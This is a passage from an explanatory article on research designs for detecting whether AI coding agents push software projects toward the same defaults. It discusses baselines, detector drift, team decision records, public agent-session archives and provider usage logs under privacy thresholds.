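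Older projects avoid this problem, but Horikawa and colleagues found that commits labelled human had also changed since 2020–2021, with longer messages and more changed lines per file. Researchers could use two baselines, one from before June 2021, when Copilot's first preview appeared, and one from the present. A loss of variety would be more convincing if it appeared against both.

Researchers would get the most reliable baseline by watching people work. This is expensive, but it avoids the hidden AI use that probably spoiled the metaphor pilot. Twenty closely observed people may be more useful than 200 unobserved ones, although twenty is too few for a precise estimate.

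### New models and more projects

A study that lasts a year may cover several versions of a model, each with different defaults. Methods for detecting AI use also go out of date. One of Horikawa and colleagues' detectors, trained on commits from earlier months, at first rated a random Copilot commit as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one 83% of the time. Within ten months, this had fallen to 61%, as fewer Copilot commits carried a standard template.

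Researchers could run a fixed set of requests on every new version of an AI model, and on the old one while it is still available. If the defaults change on the day of an update, the update is a better explanation than a gradual change in users' tastes.

AI also lets some people make far more than before, which can change the mix of work even if nobody's choices change, as with the pictures on the art platform. One person who starts making 20 websites a month shouldn't count as 20 people, so a study could take one random project per person in each period and keep the number of people the same. The study also needs to use the same sources throughout. Khosravani and Mockus warn that their counts rise partly because each new edition of the archive covers more repositories.

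### A team's own projects

A team knows what its members asked for and can find out why they accepted the result. Many software teams already keep architecture decision records, which are short notes on what they chose and why. Practitioners in the focus group described in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) used AI to keep such records up to date, and the records gave agents a memory of past decisions.

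The smallest useful way to track convergence is to list five decisions for every new project, using the four columns from the bakery example. After ten projects, the team might see that the agent had chosen the same sign-in method eight times and that nobody had considered another. The team would then have a reason to check whether the method suits all eight projects, though this pattern can't show that the field is converging. The team may want to use one method anyway, since it is easier to maintain.

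Someone should fill in the list after the first working version exists, because asking "Which sign-in method do you want?" at the start would make people specify a choice they would otherwise have left to the AI. The team should also keep the list where its agents can't read it, because an agent that sees eight earlier projects with the same method may choose it for the ninth.

For an even quicker test, the team can give the agent the original request five times, each time in an empty folder. Five identical choices suggest that the agent has a strong default, while five different ones suggest that the repetition comes from the team's own projects or habits.

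### Public archives

Researchers can see many more projects, and some archives now include the prompts. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest archive, with 635,886 sessions from 40,565 public repositories. It includes the agents' reasoning and actions. Baumann and colleagues' smaller collection also records whether a person or an agent wrote each line of the saved code, which helps show whether a choice survived. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* combines part of that collection with another source to cover 20,574 sessions.

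A small study could look at one decision, such as which testing library to use. The researcher would find 200 sessions, each from a different owner, in which an agent added a testing library to a project that had none. Two people would independently read each prompt and mark whether the user had named the library. The researcher would then compare the effective number of libraries in equal-sized samples of sessions where the user named the library and sessions where the user didn't. Projects from before June 2021 could provide a rough baseline.

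The readers would also need to check the project's instruction files, since a user can specify a library there without mentioning it in a prompt. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) found files of this general kind in 4,738 repositories. *AgentLogs* often doesn't store the instruction files with the session.

Even 200 suitable sessions might be hard to find. The archive has 317,878 pull requests, and if 1.3% add a dependency, as in the earlier study of library use, only about 4,000 would do so across all kinds of libraries. Nearly all the sessions also come from Copilot's agent, and the archive doesn't record the model for 25.3% of them. The result would mostly describe one product in fairly popular projects. People who name a library may also have unusual needs, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

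### A provider's logs

An AI company can see how its product answers the same kind of request for millions of users, but it has good reasons not to publish their conversations. Richards and colleagues note that Microsoft researchers studied 13.5 million coding conversations and released only overall figures. Another dataset, TraceLab, doesn't include its prompts. Outsiders can't use either to tell which choices users specified and which they left to the AI.

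Some privacy rules also remove evidence of variety. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for summarising how people use Claude. The system keeps a group of similar conversations only if the group contains enough accounts and conversations. Suppose that, of 1,000 projects, 600 use one tool, 300 use another, and 100 each use a different rare tool. The effective number of tools is about 3.9. If a similar rule removes the rare tools, the reported number falls by about half, to 1.9.

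The company could avoid this by computing the effective number before it removes anything and publishing the result without naming the rare tools. The smallest useful report would cover ten common decisions each month, using a random sample of accounts that stays the same size. For each decision, it would give the effective number and the share of the most common choice, separately for choices users delegated and choices they specified.

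Outside researchers could check the figures under supervision. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot that let some of them study Claude usage through this system. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) warn in *CLIOPATRA* that even summaries of many conversations can reveal private details, so such access needs strong safeguards.

A provider can also run experiments that nobody else can. When it releases a new model, it could give a random half of users access a month early and compare the two halves' choices. It could also show some users three layouts instead of one, to see whether their published websites become more varied. It would still have no comparison group working without AI and no data on its rivals' users. If several companies published figures for the same ten decisions, outsiders could at least see whether their defaults were becoming more alike.
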